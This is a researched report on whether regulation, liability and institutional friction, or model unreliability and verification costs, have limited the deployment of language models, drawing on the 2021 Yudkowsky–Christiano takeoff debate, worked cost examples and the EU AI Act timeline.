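# Regulation or unreliability: what has limited the use of language models

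## The 2021 prediction that rules and institutions would keep AI small

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, code or actions in response to instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, showed a wide audience that such a system could write passable prose on almost any subject, and ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in November 2022. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that let it carry out a task in several steps. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Nobody had built AGI before 2022, and people who expected it disagreed about how weaker AI would affect the economy in the meantime.

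Much of that disagreement concerned deployment, meaning the real use of a model with customers, staff or live systems rather than in demonstrations or pilots. Some forecasters expected rules and institutions to hold deployment back. Formal regulation consists of the statutes, binding rules, licences and regulators' orders that forbid, delay or set conditions on a use. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, which courts, contracts and insurance terms determine. Institutional friction is slowness inside organisations that no law requires, caused for example by approvals, committees, habits and old procedures. A hospital faces formal regulation when it waits for a regulator's decision and institutional friction when it waits for its own purchasing committee.

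A rival explanation is that the models' mistakes have limited their use. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated runs, changed wording and unusual cases. When a model is unreliable, people must check its output before they use it, and the time and money this takes is the verification cost. Integration cost is the expense of connecting a model to an organisation's data, software and working procedures. It doesn't fit neatly under either explanation, because old procedures are also a form of institutional friction.

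All these obstacles can be present at once, but some may matter much more than others. The binding constraint is the one whose removal would increase deployment the most if nothing else changed.

### Christiano's forecast and Yudkowsky's reply

The argument about what would hold AI back began as a side issue in a debate about how quickly AI would transform the world. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He turned this into a claim about world output, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated in detail. He predicted that there would be a complete four-year period in which output doubled before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano put the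 rate at the time of the exchange at 3–4%, at which output takes around twenty years to double. He accepted that the AI of the day was slow to deploy, but he thought that powerful AI would be fast to deploy and that systems taking an intermediate length of time would come in between.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the essay was almost entirely wrong. On 14 September 2021 he posted a running commentary on it in a chat channel, and the two men then argued until after midnight. The transcript appeared that November. In his view, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AGI kills everyone, and an AI boom does not have to come first.

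Some of Yudkowsky's reasoning was about intelligence itself rather than rules. He argued that small changes in design can produce enormous changes in ability, as they did between the ancestors of chimpanzees and those of humans. But on deployment, he wrote that "an awful lot" of his own model came down to "adoption lag and regulatory lag and bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries". He argued that if doubling output mattered so much to anybody, countries could open their borders and build houses, but that the law forbids this and would also forbid AIs to build houses.

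Yudkowsky argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it. On this account, design was no longer the binding constraint, so an AI that cut it from a day to an hour would change almost nothing. If the whole process takes two years, even eliminating the design day would shorten it by only about 0.14%.

He thought most of the physical economy worked this way. He told Christiano that the costs of aircraft and medical technology were mainly regulatory, and that innovations across the economy now succeeded only if they were clever enough to get around the bureaucracy. His example was digital money. Improving e-gold, an early online currency, by 10% would have achieved nothing because e-gold was already illegal. Somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which escaped regulation long enough to become enormous.

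Yudkowsky applied the same idea to self-driving cars. He wrote that a company that had built world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the car would not be approved until a few years later, after the world had ended.

Yudkowsky also described a limit on AI's economic effect that had nothing to do with law. A week after the first exchange, he and Christiano discussed the subject again with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Yudkowsky said that world output is the sum of more little things than almost any other measure, and that production passes through many stages of bottlenecks, so even a large jump in one component hardly changes the total. He called this a major reason to expect AI to have little effect on output figures before AGI.

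Many readers know the argument from Scott Alexander's 2022 summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which places government regulation first among Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting the four-year doubling. Alexander writes that regulations "make it hard to deploy imperfect things", and that deploying even perfect things is not trivial. The summary is fair, but it leaves out companies, which Yudkowsky had put in the same sentence as countries, and it ties regulation to imperfection. When a regulator keeps a system off the road because it is faulty, an engineer who fixes the fault and a legislator who relaxes the rule can both say that they removed the obstacle.

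Alexander also called the disagreement about regulation "contingent". Yudkowsky could be wrong about regulators and still be right that AI ability will jump suddenly. The economic record can therefore settle the question about regulators, but it gives no evidence either way about a sudden jump.

### The exceptions Yudkowsky allowed

Yudkowsky allowed that AI could make money before the end in areas where he thought officials had little control. For example, a company might deploy superhuman translation six months before AGI and make a lot of money from it. He doubted that this would raise world output much, because language is only one of the barriers to trade and to hiring across borders.

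Coding was another lightly regulated industry. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code, and Christiano thought it was still useless in practice. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. If he had to bet on where income would suddenly jump, he would pick "a relatively unregulated industry like Codex or anime waifus". "Anime waifus" here means AI companions styled after Japanese cartoon heroines, and he meant the example more seriously than it sounds.

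Christiano then asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if, ten years later, AI were a pretty big deal but AGI had still not arrived. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. Such a world might have a much better Codex, and it might have self-driving cars, since ten years is long enough for regulators in many countries to approve them. AI companions running on GPT-6 might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and cause a growing moral panic. Robotaxis on public roads in the 2020s therefore count against him less than the joke about the car suggests.

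These allowances make the forecast harder to refute, but they also make it more specific. AI should make money in code, translation and companionship well before it does in housebuilding or medicine. The forecast also had an upper limit. Christiano imagined Google alone spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky replied that bureaucratic obstacles would keep this from producing much, though he supposed that the spending itself could add hundreds of billions a year to world output. Christiano then described trillions of dollars of investment, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

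### Factories, software and friendly jurisdictions

Yudkowsky asked where there was room for a general AI revolution if AI was too weak to overthrow governments. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and the computers and everything else that goes into a data centre. He added that the word "factories" covers a thousand different things. He found it reasonable that some jurisdictions would refuse to build, but improbable that the whole world would.

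Yudkowsky replied with the example of immigration. He said that every developed country rejects open borders, and that regulatory regimes make the same mistakes with a precision people could never achieve if they were trying to coordinate. The disagreement matters because businesses can escape a national ban by moving if rules differ between countries, which limits the harm to the world, but they have nowhere to go if governments copy one another. The answer may also vary by industry, because a company can choose which country to build a chip plant in, while patients usually can't choose where they are treated.

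Christiano's own near-term expectations were modest. He guessed that Codex's revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually, which gives at most $320 million after five doublings. He thought that redirecting existing spending on technology research could bring revenue for AI as a whole to a few hundred billion dollars a year, and that Google and its peers might grow to 10–20% of the American economy. Google alone was then about 1%.

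The most detailed case against the prediction that regulation would keep AI small came from Carl Shulman, a researcher whose views had shaped much of the thinking at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he and Yudkowsky debated a breakdown of American output by industry. Shulman said he did not believe that regulation blocks every large increase in output, and he went through the sectors looking for places where the law did not restrict automation.

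| Sector | Shulman's rough size | What he thought limited or allowed automation |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | The law permits robotic factories; robots are cheap enough only for some tasks |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Little regulation; robotics software is the limit |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators are keen; the cars do not yet match human accident rates |
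| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | About a trillion | The law mostly permits machines to take orders and track stock |
| Software | Close to half a trillion | Almost no regulation of how developers work |
| Finance | Over a trillion | Room for AI in sales and management |
| Medicine and law | No figure | A licence-holder can pass on the machine's advice |

Shulman said the obstacle in factories, warehouses and cars was what the machines could do and what they cost. This is the rival explanation to regulation, and he gave it four years before anyone had much data on it. For medicine and law, he argued instead that the licence stays in force but one licensed person with a machine can serve far more clients, so the rule limits output less than it seems to.

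Yudkowsky replied that the list named hopeful factors without saying how much to allow for things going badly. He said the same reasoning, applied in early 2020, would have wrongly predicted that some country would build vaccine factories well before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the vaccines, and sell doses to whoever would pay. Shulman pointed out that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy. He also said he had correctly bet that vaccines would be approved and deployed faster than ever before, though he had lost another bet on how well the United States would control the pandemic. The vaccine example is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggested. Regulators fell far short of what was possible, but they also moved at record speed that year, and pharmaceuticals are not a typical sector.

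They also disagreed about warehouses. Yudkowsky said Amazon could not ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fell tenfold. Shulman answered that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had plenty of market share to win. They were arguing here about how much demand there is for one cheaper step in a long chain, and neither man mentioned a regulator.

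Yudkowsky eventually conceded that companies would use chatbots to replace customer service that they "already hated and previously outsourced", and that its quality would drop further. He could also imagine massive use of AI chips in a world that stayed "economically sad". Overall, he expected output figures to show business as usual until shortly before the end.

### Other forecasts from the same year

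In a separate argument in 2021, Matthew Barnett, who has since worked at the research group Epoch AI, found it difficult to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years. He argued that most technologies take decades to go from development to wide effect. He also thought people were overrating how general the AI of the time was, much as researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had overrated what solving chess would bring. Finally, he expected regulation to slow AI as it had slowed nuclear energy.

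One critic objected that a country that slows adoption falls behind and a company that slows it goes bankrupt, so regulators eventually have no choice but to allow it. The reply was that this reasoning would rule out excessive regulation anywhere, yet nuclear power seemed to be a case of it. The critic answered that even old reactors, paid off long ago, produce electricity at roughly the price of solar and gas, so deregulation would gain little. Cost may therefore have kept nuclear power small, even though it is the standard example of a technology limited by rules. Another objection was that governments can restrict products much more easily than they can restrict people writing and testing code in a laboratory. This fits Yudkowsky's picture rather well, since it implies that rules could hold back products while research continued.

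Barnett later lowered his estimate to 10–15 years, according to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, but the person who posted it had not listened to the podcast and could not vouch for the summary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, also predicted a small economic effect, but for different reasons. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo 2021), published in August 2021, a month before Yudkowsky's commentary, describes the next five years year by year. In 2022 chatbots are fun and erratic. In 2023 money pours into new applications, most of which "don't actually work yet". Some start to work in 2024, but for most tasks nobody can get the systems to perform acceptably all the time, and any effect on output is too small to detect. In 2026 AI assistants can handle serious economic tasks. Startups multiply and the stock market booms, but world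 economic growth has not accelerated.

Regulation hardly figures in Kokotajlo's forecast. He expected various countries to pass rules against AI propaganda by 2026, with patchy coverage and poor enforcement, but he did not say these rules would hold back ordinary commercial use. In his forecast, commercial applications fail at first because they are not good enough, and succeed once developers have bigger and more advanced models. Similarly, the popular explanation for the absence of self-driving cars in his imagined 2023 is that machine learning cannot handle the complexity of the real world, while a minority thinks that much larger models could, if anyone could afford them.

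His record gives this version some weight. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 as fully correct, nine as ambiguous or partly correct, and seven as wrong. The grading took about an hour and rested mostly on intuition. The grader's impression was that the technical predictions held up better than those about society, which is a reason for caution here because predictions about deployment are partly predictions about society.

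A year later, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo to grade his own essay. Kokotajlo thought he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he said the number was already in the billions. He admitted that he had overestimated how quickly the industry would build new chip factories. This error is also relevant to Christiano's list, because semiconductors may have room to grow, but only as fast as people can build the factories.

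### The forecast that errors would be the limit

Outside this circle, the best-known sceptics were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist. Both had argued for years that deep learning, the method behind language models, was too brittle to trust in conditions that differed from its training data. On that view, regulation isn't needed to explain slow adoption, because buyers will stop using a product once they find that it fails on unusual cases.

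Yudkowsky also held a version of this view, though later summaries of the debate tend to omit this. On 21 September he told Christiano that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that does very well in 99% of road situations but is still "economically almost worthless". Christiano agreed that GPT-3 was of little use, but thought that its being dumb mattered far more than its failure to cover every case. In their discussion, Christiano and colleagues did not suggest that a law was keeping GPT-3 out of offices.

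Yudkowsky argued that if people could still build new cities, they could fence them off, allow only self-driving cars that handle 99% of situations inside, and get large economic gains from imperfect machines. Because people can't build those cities, he said, the cars must handle the last 1% of situations too before they can bring such gains.

The fenced city is far-fetched, but it shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Supplying the car's missing 1% would make it worth having on ordinary roads, once regulators approved it, while relaxing the rules on building would make the current car worth having in the new city. Both changes would increase deployment, and the binding constraint is the one whose removal would increase it more. Nobody in the 2021 exchanges had the numbers to compare them. Similarly, a company can redesign an office job so that a model handles only the cases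 it handles well. Whether companies do so depends partly on law, partly on their willingness to change old procedures, and partly on how easily anyone can tell which cases those are.

### Four claims to score

Christiano complained more than once that he had no way to check Yudkowsky's view before the end of the world. He was partly right, because Yudkowsky often said that his model allowed an outcome but didn't require it. But Yudkowsky said enough about deployment to commit himself to four claims, each of which can be right or wrong independently of the others.

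One claim is that formal rules and liability would block valuable uses. Supporting this claim requires cases in which a system worked and somebody wanted to use it, but a statute, a licensing requirement, a regulator's order or the prospect of damages stopped or delayed them. Cases in which regulators held back a system because it kept failing are much weaker support. Yudkowsky wrote about regulation and bureaucracy, not lawsuits, but this report extends the claim to liability because a duty to pay for harm can deter a use as surely as a ban.

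The prediction included from the start that organisations would be slow even where no law made them so. Yudkowsky's phrase about sclerosis covered companies, and when Christiano summed up the view as including "general sluggishness and unwillingness to do things", Yudkowsky did not dispute the description and added further reasons. Some of the trouble with integration therefore supports his prediction. If a bank takes two years to connect a model to its records, the delay fits his prediction if it arose because each department insisted on its own review, but supports the rival account if the time went on repairing the records or stopping the model from misreading them. Surveys of managers about "integration" seldom separate the two causes.

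If rules and institutions keep AI small, lightly regulated niches should be exceptions. AI use should grow faster in coding, translation and AI companions than in medicine and construction, and the gap should depend on regulation, not only on the difficulty of the work. This is hard to test with coding because programmers face few regulations and can also run code to see whether it works, so either could explain fast adoption of coding tools. Comparing tasks that are equally easy to check but regulated to different degrees would give better evidence.

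Yudkowsky predicted that the total would stay small until AGI. Christiano's original test set a very high bar of 19% growth a year for four years. They also discussed a lower bar, a single year of 10% growth in world output before the end, which Christiano thought very likely and Yudkowsky thought "genuinely hard" to get. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, and they stopped for the night without agreeing on terms. Yudkowsky also warned that sellers' income can understate what a tool is worth, because competition passes much of the value on to buyers, so revenue and output need to be considered separately. A small total would not by itself show that he was right about the cause. Kokotajlo also forecast a small total, in a scenario with almost no regulation, and anyone who thought the models too unreliable to use would have done the same.

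## How errors, rules and costs enter the decision to deploy

Comparing the obstacles to deployment requires a common unit, and money per task is the simplest. An organisation gains from giving a recurring task to a language model if the model saves more than it costs in errors, checking, integration and compliance with rules. For a single task:

gain = V − e(1 − d)L − c − k − F/N

Here V is what the organisation saves when the model does the task, e is the model's error rate, and L is the cost of an error that gets through. A check catches a share d of the errors and costs c. Complying with rules costs k. F is the one-off cost of integration, which the organisation spreads over N tasks. If nobody checks the output, c and d are zero. The organisation deploys the model when the gain is above zero.

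### A task that saves $20

Suppose a model saves $20 on each task but gets 5% of them wrong, and each error costs $400. Without review, errors cost an average of $20 per task, which cancels the saving. If a reviewer spends $5 worth of time on each output and catches 90% of the errors, the average loss falls to $2 and the net saving is $13. If a rule adds another $5 per task, perhaps for record-keeping and audits, the net saving falls to $8.

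| Situation | Error losses | Check | Compliance | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check, no rule | $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check, no rule | $2 | $5 | $0 | $13 |
| Check and rule | $2 | $5 | $5 | $8 |
| Perfect model, rule, no check | $0 | $0 | $5 | $15 |
| Perfect model, rule, check still required by law | $0 | $5 | $5 | $10 |

The binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal, on its own, adds the most to the $8. Repealing the rule adds $5, while a perfect model that needs no check adds $7, so errors are the somewhat bigger obstacle. But if the law requires a human check however good the model is, a perfect model adds only $2, and the rule is the bigger obstacle. In both cases, the organisation's costs before any change are $2 in losses, $5 for checking and $5 for compliance, so its accounts alone can't show which constraint is binding.

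Where the law requires the check, the two separate effects also don't sum to the combined effect. Repealing all the rules adds $5 and perfecting the model adds $2, but doing both adds $12. The extra $5 is the price of the check. It can't be attributed to regulation or unreliability alone, because the organisation saves it only if the law no longer requires the check and the model no longer needs it.

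Lower costs can also raise profit without increasing deployment. With total costs of $12 per task, the organisation uses the model on tasks where it saves more than $12. Repealing the rule lowers this threshold to $7, and a perfect model with no compulsory check lowers it to $5. An office where the model saves $30 on every task would earn more from either change but would not use the model more.

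The example leaves out the costs of redoing work and of integration. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar formula that includes the cost of redoing work when a check finds an error. In the example, the reviewer finds an error in 4.5% of tasks, and losing the $20 saving on those takes away another 90 cents per task on average. Integration can matter much more. If it costs $80,000 and an office handles 10,000 such tasks a year, the $8 gain per task repays it in one year. An office with 1,000 tasks a year would need ten years and probably wouldn't start, even though the model and the law are the same.

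### Why better models may change little at first

Halving the error rate to 2.5% raises the gain only from $8 to $9, because the check is still worth paying for. The organisation can drop the check once the check prevents less than $5 of losses per task, which happens at an error rate of about 1.4%. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1.4% adds $1.44 to the gain, and reducing it from there to zero adds another $5.56. An improvement from 5% to 2% would therefore have little effect on deployment even if there were no rules, though someone who saw this might blame regulation.

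Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result for whole workflows. In their economic model, a firm's work is a sequence of required steps. AI can carry out several consecutive steps without review, with a person checking only the last output. For example, AI might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, which a data scientist would then check. Because one check covers the whole chain, the firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid adding another check. Long chains are worthwhile only if AI is reliable at every step. Small improvements in AI may therefore change little until they reach a threshold, when the firm reorganises a lot of work at once.

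Demirer and colleagues compared this model with data on which tasks people already give to AI. Steps done by AI formed consecutive blocks far more often than expected by chance, and AI was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring ones. This fits the idea that checking takes a lot of effort. But shared integration work could produce the same pattern, since connecting a language model to a database helps with every step that uses that database.

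Organisations can also save money by checking selectively. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts grade a model's answers on pilot tasks. The organisation uses their grades to set a threshold, releases answers that pass it and sends the rest to a person. Suppose this filter released answers to 80% of the $20 tasks, and 0.5% of those answers were wrong. Averaged over all tasks, checking the rest would cost $1 and error losses would rise to $3.44, but the gain would increase from $8 to $10.56. A law that required a person to review every output would prohibit selective checking.

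All this assumes that the organisation knows the error rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the fact that a model can be reliable on one task and poor at a similar one, so a user can learn little from its average accuracy. If users can't easily check how it performs on their own task, they may avoid a useful tool for fear of a rare disaster. In that case, better models alone might not help much, but training and testing might. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) treats capability as determining which tasks AI can take on, and reliability as determining how much checking and rework each task needs.

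### How errors compound over many steps

Agents take many steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If each of N necessary steps succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is p^N. For ten steps, that chance is about 60% when p is 95% and about 90% when p is 99%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even when p is 99%, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

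The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. Under these assumptions, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step. For a success rate of one half, that is about 13 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

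Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This model fitted the research organisation METR's published results for 170 mostly technical tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve did. It implies that raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% shortens the feasible task by a factor of about 70. METR had found that the length of feasible tasks doubled every seven months, and at that rate agents would need about four years to complete tasks of the original length 99% of the time. Years could therefore pass between an impressive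 demonstration and a dependable product even if regulators caused no delay.

Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption, and it can make estimates of success on long tasks too low or too high. If a system fails at every step in 5% of its runs and at none in the rest, it completes ten steps in a row 95% of the time, whereas independent errors at the same rate would give 60%. But an early mistake can also make later steps more likely to fail. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that most of the ten models it tested did worse on long tasks than independent errors would predict, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell as a run went on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It concludes that runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that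 researchers can't yet predict which.

Checks and retries can raise the success rate a lot. Suppose a check after each of the ten steps catches 90% of the errors, and the agent then gets one more try, which again succeeds 95% of the time. Each step now succeeds 99.3% of the time, and the whole task about 93% instead of 60%. The improvement disappears if the agent repeats its misunderstanding on the second try. Checking may also cost too much. A programming agent can run automated tests for almost nothing, but having a person check ten steps of legal research at $5 each costs $50.

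### Where the two explanations overlap

The $400 cost of an error may depend on the law. Suppose that $100 is the organisation's own loss and $300 is compensation it must pay to a customer. If a legislature abolished the duty to compensate, an unchecked error would cost the organisation an average of only $5 per task. It would then do best to stop checking, and its gain would rise from $8 to $10, but its customers would lose an average of $15 per task. In this example, liability was preventing unchecked use that would do more harm than good. The real figure depends on how much courts award and how often.

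Economists therefore have to decide where to count such costs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) divides the risk of using AI into reliability, compliance and reputation and adds all three to the cost of AI. It doesn't derive these components from a theory of regulation or liability, so it can't show how much of the compliance cost would disappear if the models became more reliable.

Many rules exist because systems make mistakes. A legislature may require a doctor to approve each output because earlier tools misled doctors, and it may drop the requirement once the tools improve. In that case, better models would eventually remove both costs. But laws often stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, and while this one does, the perfect model in the example gains $10 instead of $15. The $5 lost during this delay is a regulatory cost even if the original rule was sensible.

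Rules that don't exist yet can also stop projects. Suppose the office with 10,000 tasks a year and an integration cost of $80,000 will have those tasks for three years. Without a ban, it would make $160,000 after integration costs. But the managers think there is a 60% chance that a regulator will ban the use in six months, in which case they would lose $40,000. Starting now would still earn $40,000 on average. Waiting six months to see what the regulator does would earn $48,000 on average, because they would avoid paying for integration if the ban came. It is therefore sensible for them to wait, even if the ban never comes, and a survey of existing laws would not find the reason for the delay.

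### Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of diffusion

The best-known general argument for slow deployment attributes it to a combination of errors, rules and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from people and firms adopting them. They argue that each has its own speed limit, so AI's economic effects will take decades even if the methods improve very quickly. They compare AI to electricity. American factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around production lines.

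Their argument about errors is strongest for decisions that can seriously harm people. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of prediction in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They say the main reason is safety, because developers can't easily anticipate how a complex model will behave in use. They cite a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

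Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety limits are "often enforced through regulation", as when the FDA supervises medical devices. They think market forces would impose many of the same limits, because AI that people can't control well is too prone to error to make business sense. But they also accept that some rules are too burdensome, and they expect organisations to change slowly even where safety is not at stake. For instance, much of what a firm knows isn't written down, so a model can't read it. They therefore agree with Yudkowsky that institutions are slow, but they give a different reason for many of the rules.

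They are also sceptical of having a person approve every output. They argue that this removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving without looking or a less careful competitor wins the business. In the worked example, if a bored reviewer catches only 30% of the errors instead of 90%, the $8 gain becomes a $4 loss. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic stops, which don't need a person for each decision.

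They call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff", because rules can also make deployment easier. It was unclear how United States law applied to small drones until the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements in 2016, and drones then spread quickly. In the model, such a rule adds to the compliance cost but reduces the fear of unknown liability, so deployment can rise. This makes the number of laws a weaker test of how much regulation has limited use.

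The essay is less useful for deciding which limit is binding. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they listed building products, changing workflows and dealing with regulation as separate sources of delay without ranking them. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. The threshold in the worked example supports this objection, since deployment can stay flat through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly.

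### Would competition between countries erode the rules?

Economists who study very fast growth have asked whether rules could hold back a whole economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. This could happen if AI replaced human labour, because more output would pay for more AI workers, who would then produce still more. Davidson thought explosive growth was plausible this century but far from certain. One of his main reservations was the kind of bottleneck Yudkowsky had described, where tasks nobody has automated can limit total output.

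*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much unautomated tasks would limit economic output. If we make a plausible assumption about how poorly one task substitutes for another, and output on the automated tasks is almost unlimited, total output rises by a factor of 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that remain unautomated. If 10% of tasks remain, output can rise a hundredfold. If half remain, it can rise fourfold, and if 90% remain, by only 23%. The calculation is the same whether the law reserves those tasks for people or the machines can't do them. Rules could therefore keep AI's effect on output small only if they covered a large share of the economy, or if the machines also failed at much of the rest.

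In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado thought AI might change "everything except the economy", as he believed computers and smartphones largely had. He pointed to housing, energy, transport and health, large sectors in which he saw regulation as a major obstacle.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat regulation as a serious objection and cite Yudkowsky's 2021 arguments. They count firms' reluctance to let AI work unsupervised for fear of liability as part of regulation. They reply that countries won't easily coordinate to restrict a technology that could bring huge economic and military advantages. They think nuclear arms control is a better comparison than Barnett's, nuclear energy, because governments did coordinate on arms control but some countries built the weapons anyway. Training AI also gets cheaper over time, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance. They cite England, which banned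 the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, workers and blueprints for decades, and the government had given up the bans by the 1840s. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth.

The English example shows that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals. It is weaker evidence about whether a country will let its own hospitals or law firms use one, since England never banned the machines at home. Erdil and Besiroglu are also writing about AI that can replace most human labour. A government that forgoes a tenfold increase in output will come under great pressure to change its laws, but one whose rules cost $5 on a task where AI saves $20 may hardly notice. Competition may therefore overturn rules in the long run but have little effect on them while AI is only moderately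 useful. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, and Yudkowsky's forecast required only that the delay last until AGI.

### Human checking as the scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the binding constraint on growth is people's capacity to verify results, rather than the models or the law. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, so it falls much more slowly, if at all. As agents do more, people can check a smaller share of their work.

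It also argues that chat, images and short pieces of code spread first because a person can check each of them in seconds. The spread of code fits both this theory and Yudkowsky's, but the two predict different outcomes for a lightly regulated task whose results are hard to check, such as advice on business strategy. Yudkowsky's theory predicts fast adoption, while a theory based on the cost of checking predicts that firms will either adopt slowly or go without checks.

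Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to release AI work without verifying it. When automation is cheap and checking is expensive, a firm can profit from doing so if others bear most of the harm, as the customers did in the example without liability. A shortage of verification might then reduce the value of what AI produces without reducing deployment. Measured output could rise even though much of it was faulty. Their proposed remedies include businesses that insure the results of AI work and liability rules that make firms pay for the harm it causes. On this view, a law that slows deployment may increase AI's real contribution to the economy.

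They also expect fewer people to become good enough to check AI's work, because experts learn by doing routine work as juniors, and AI may take over that work. They consider it risky to use one AI system to check another, because both may miss the same errors.

The argument depends heavily on checking remaining expensive. Automated tests already make much of the checking in programming cheap, and selective review can reduce the human part elsewhere. The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements of how fast the cost of checking is falling in any particular occupation. If that cost fell as fast as the cost of automation, there would be no shortage of checkers, and compliance costs would account for a larger share of whatever still limited deployment.

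## The laws that governed language models from 2022 to 2026

Among the main AI jurisdictions, only China had a standing rule that public chatbots need permission before release. The European Union passed the longest AI statute and then postponed its most expensive part, while Britain relied on existing regulators. The United States passed no general AI statute, but in June 2026 the government made one company withdraw two models and asked another to limit a launch.

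### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Its high-risk tier covers AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. A lighter tier requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Writing code, drafting letters and summarising reports normally fall outside these tiers.

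The Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. They must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also notify the European Commission, test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer can release the model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

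These rules take effect on different dates, given below from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. The fines are the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide turnover.

| Applies from | Rule | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices | €35 million or 7% |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, with fines only from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
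| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and marking of generated content | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent; content marking for systems already on sale | €35 million or 7% for the ban |
| 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | High-risk AI inside regulated products | €15 million or 3% |

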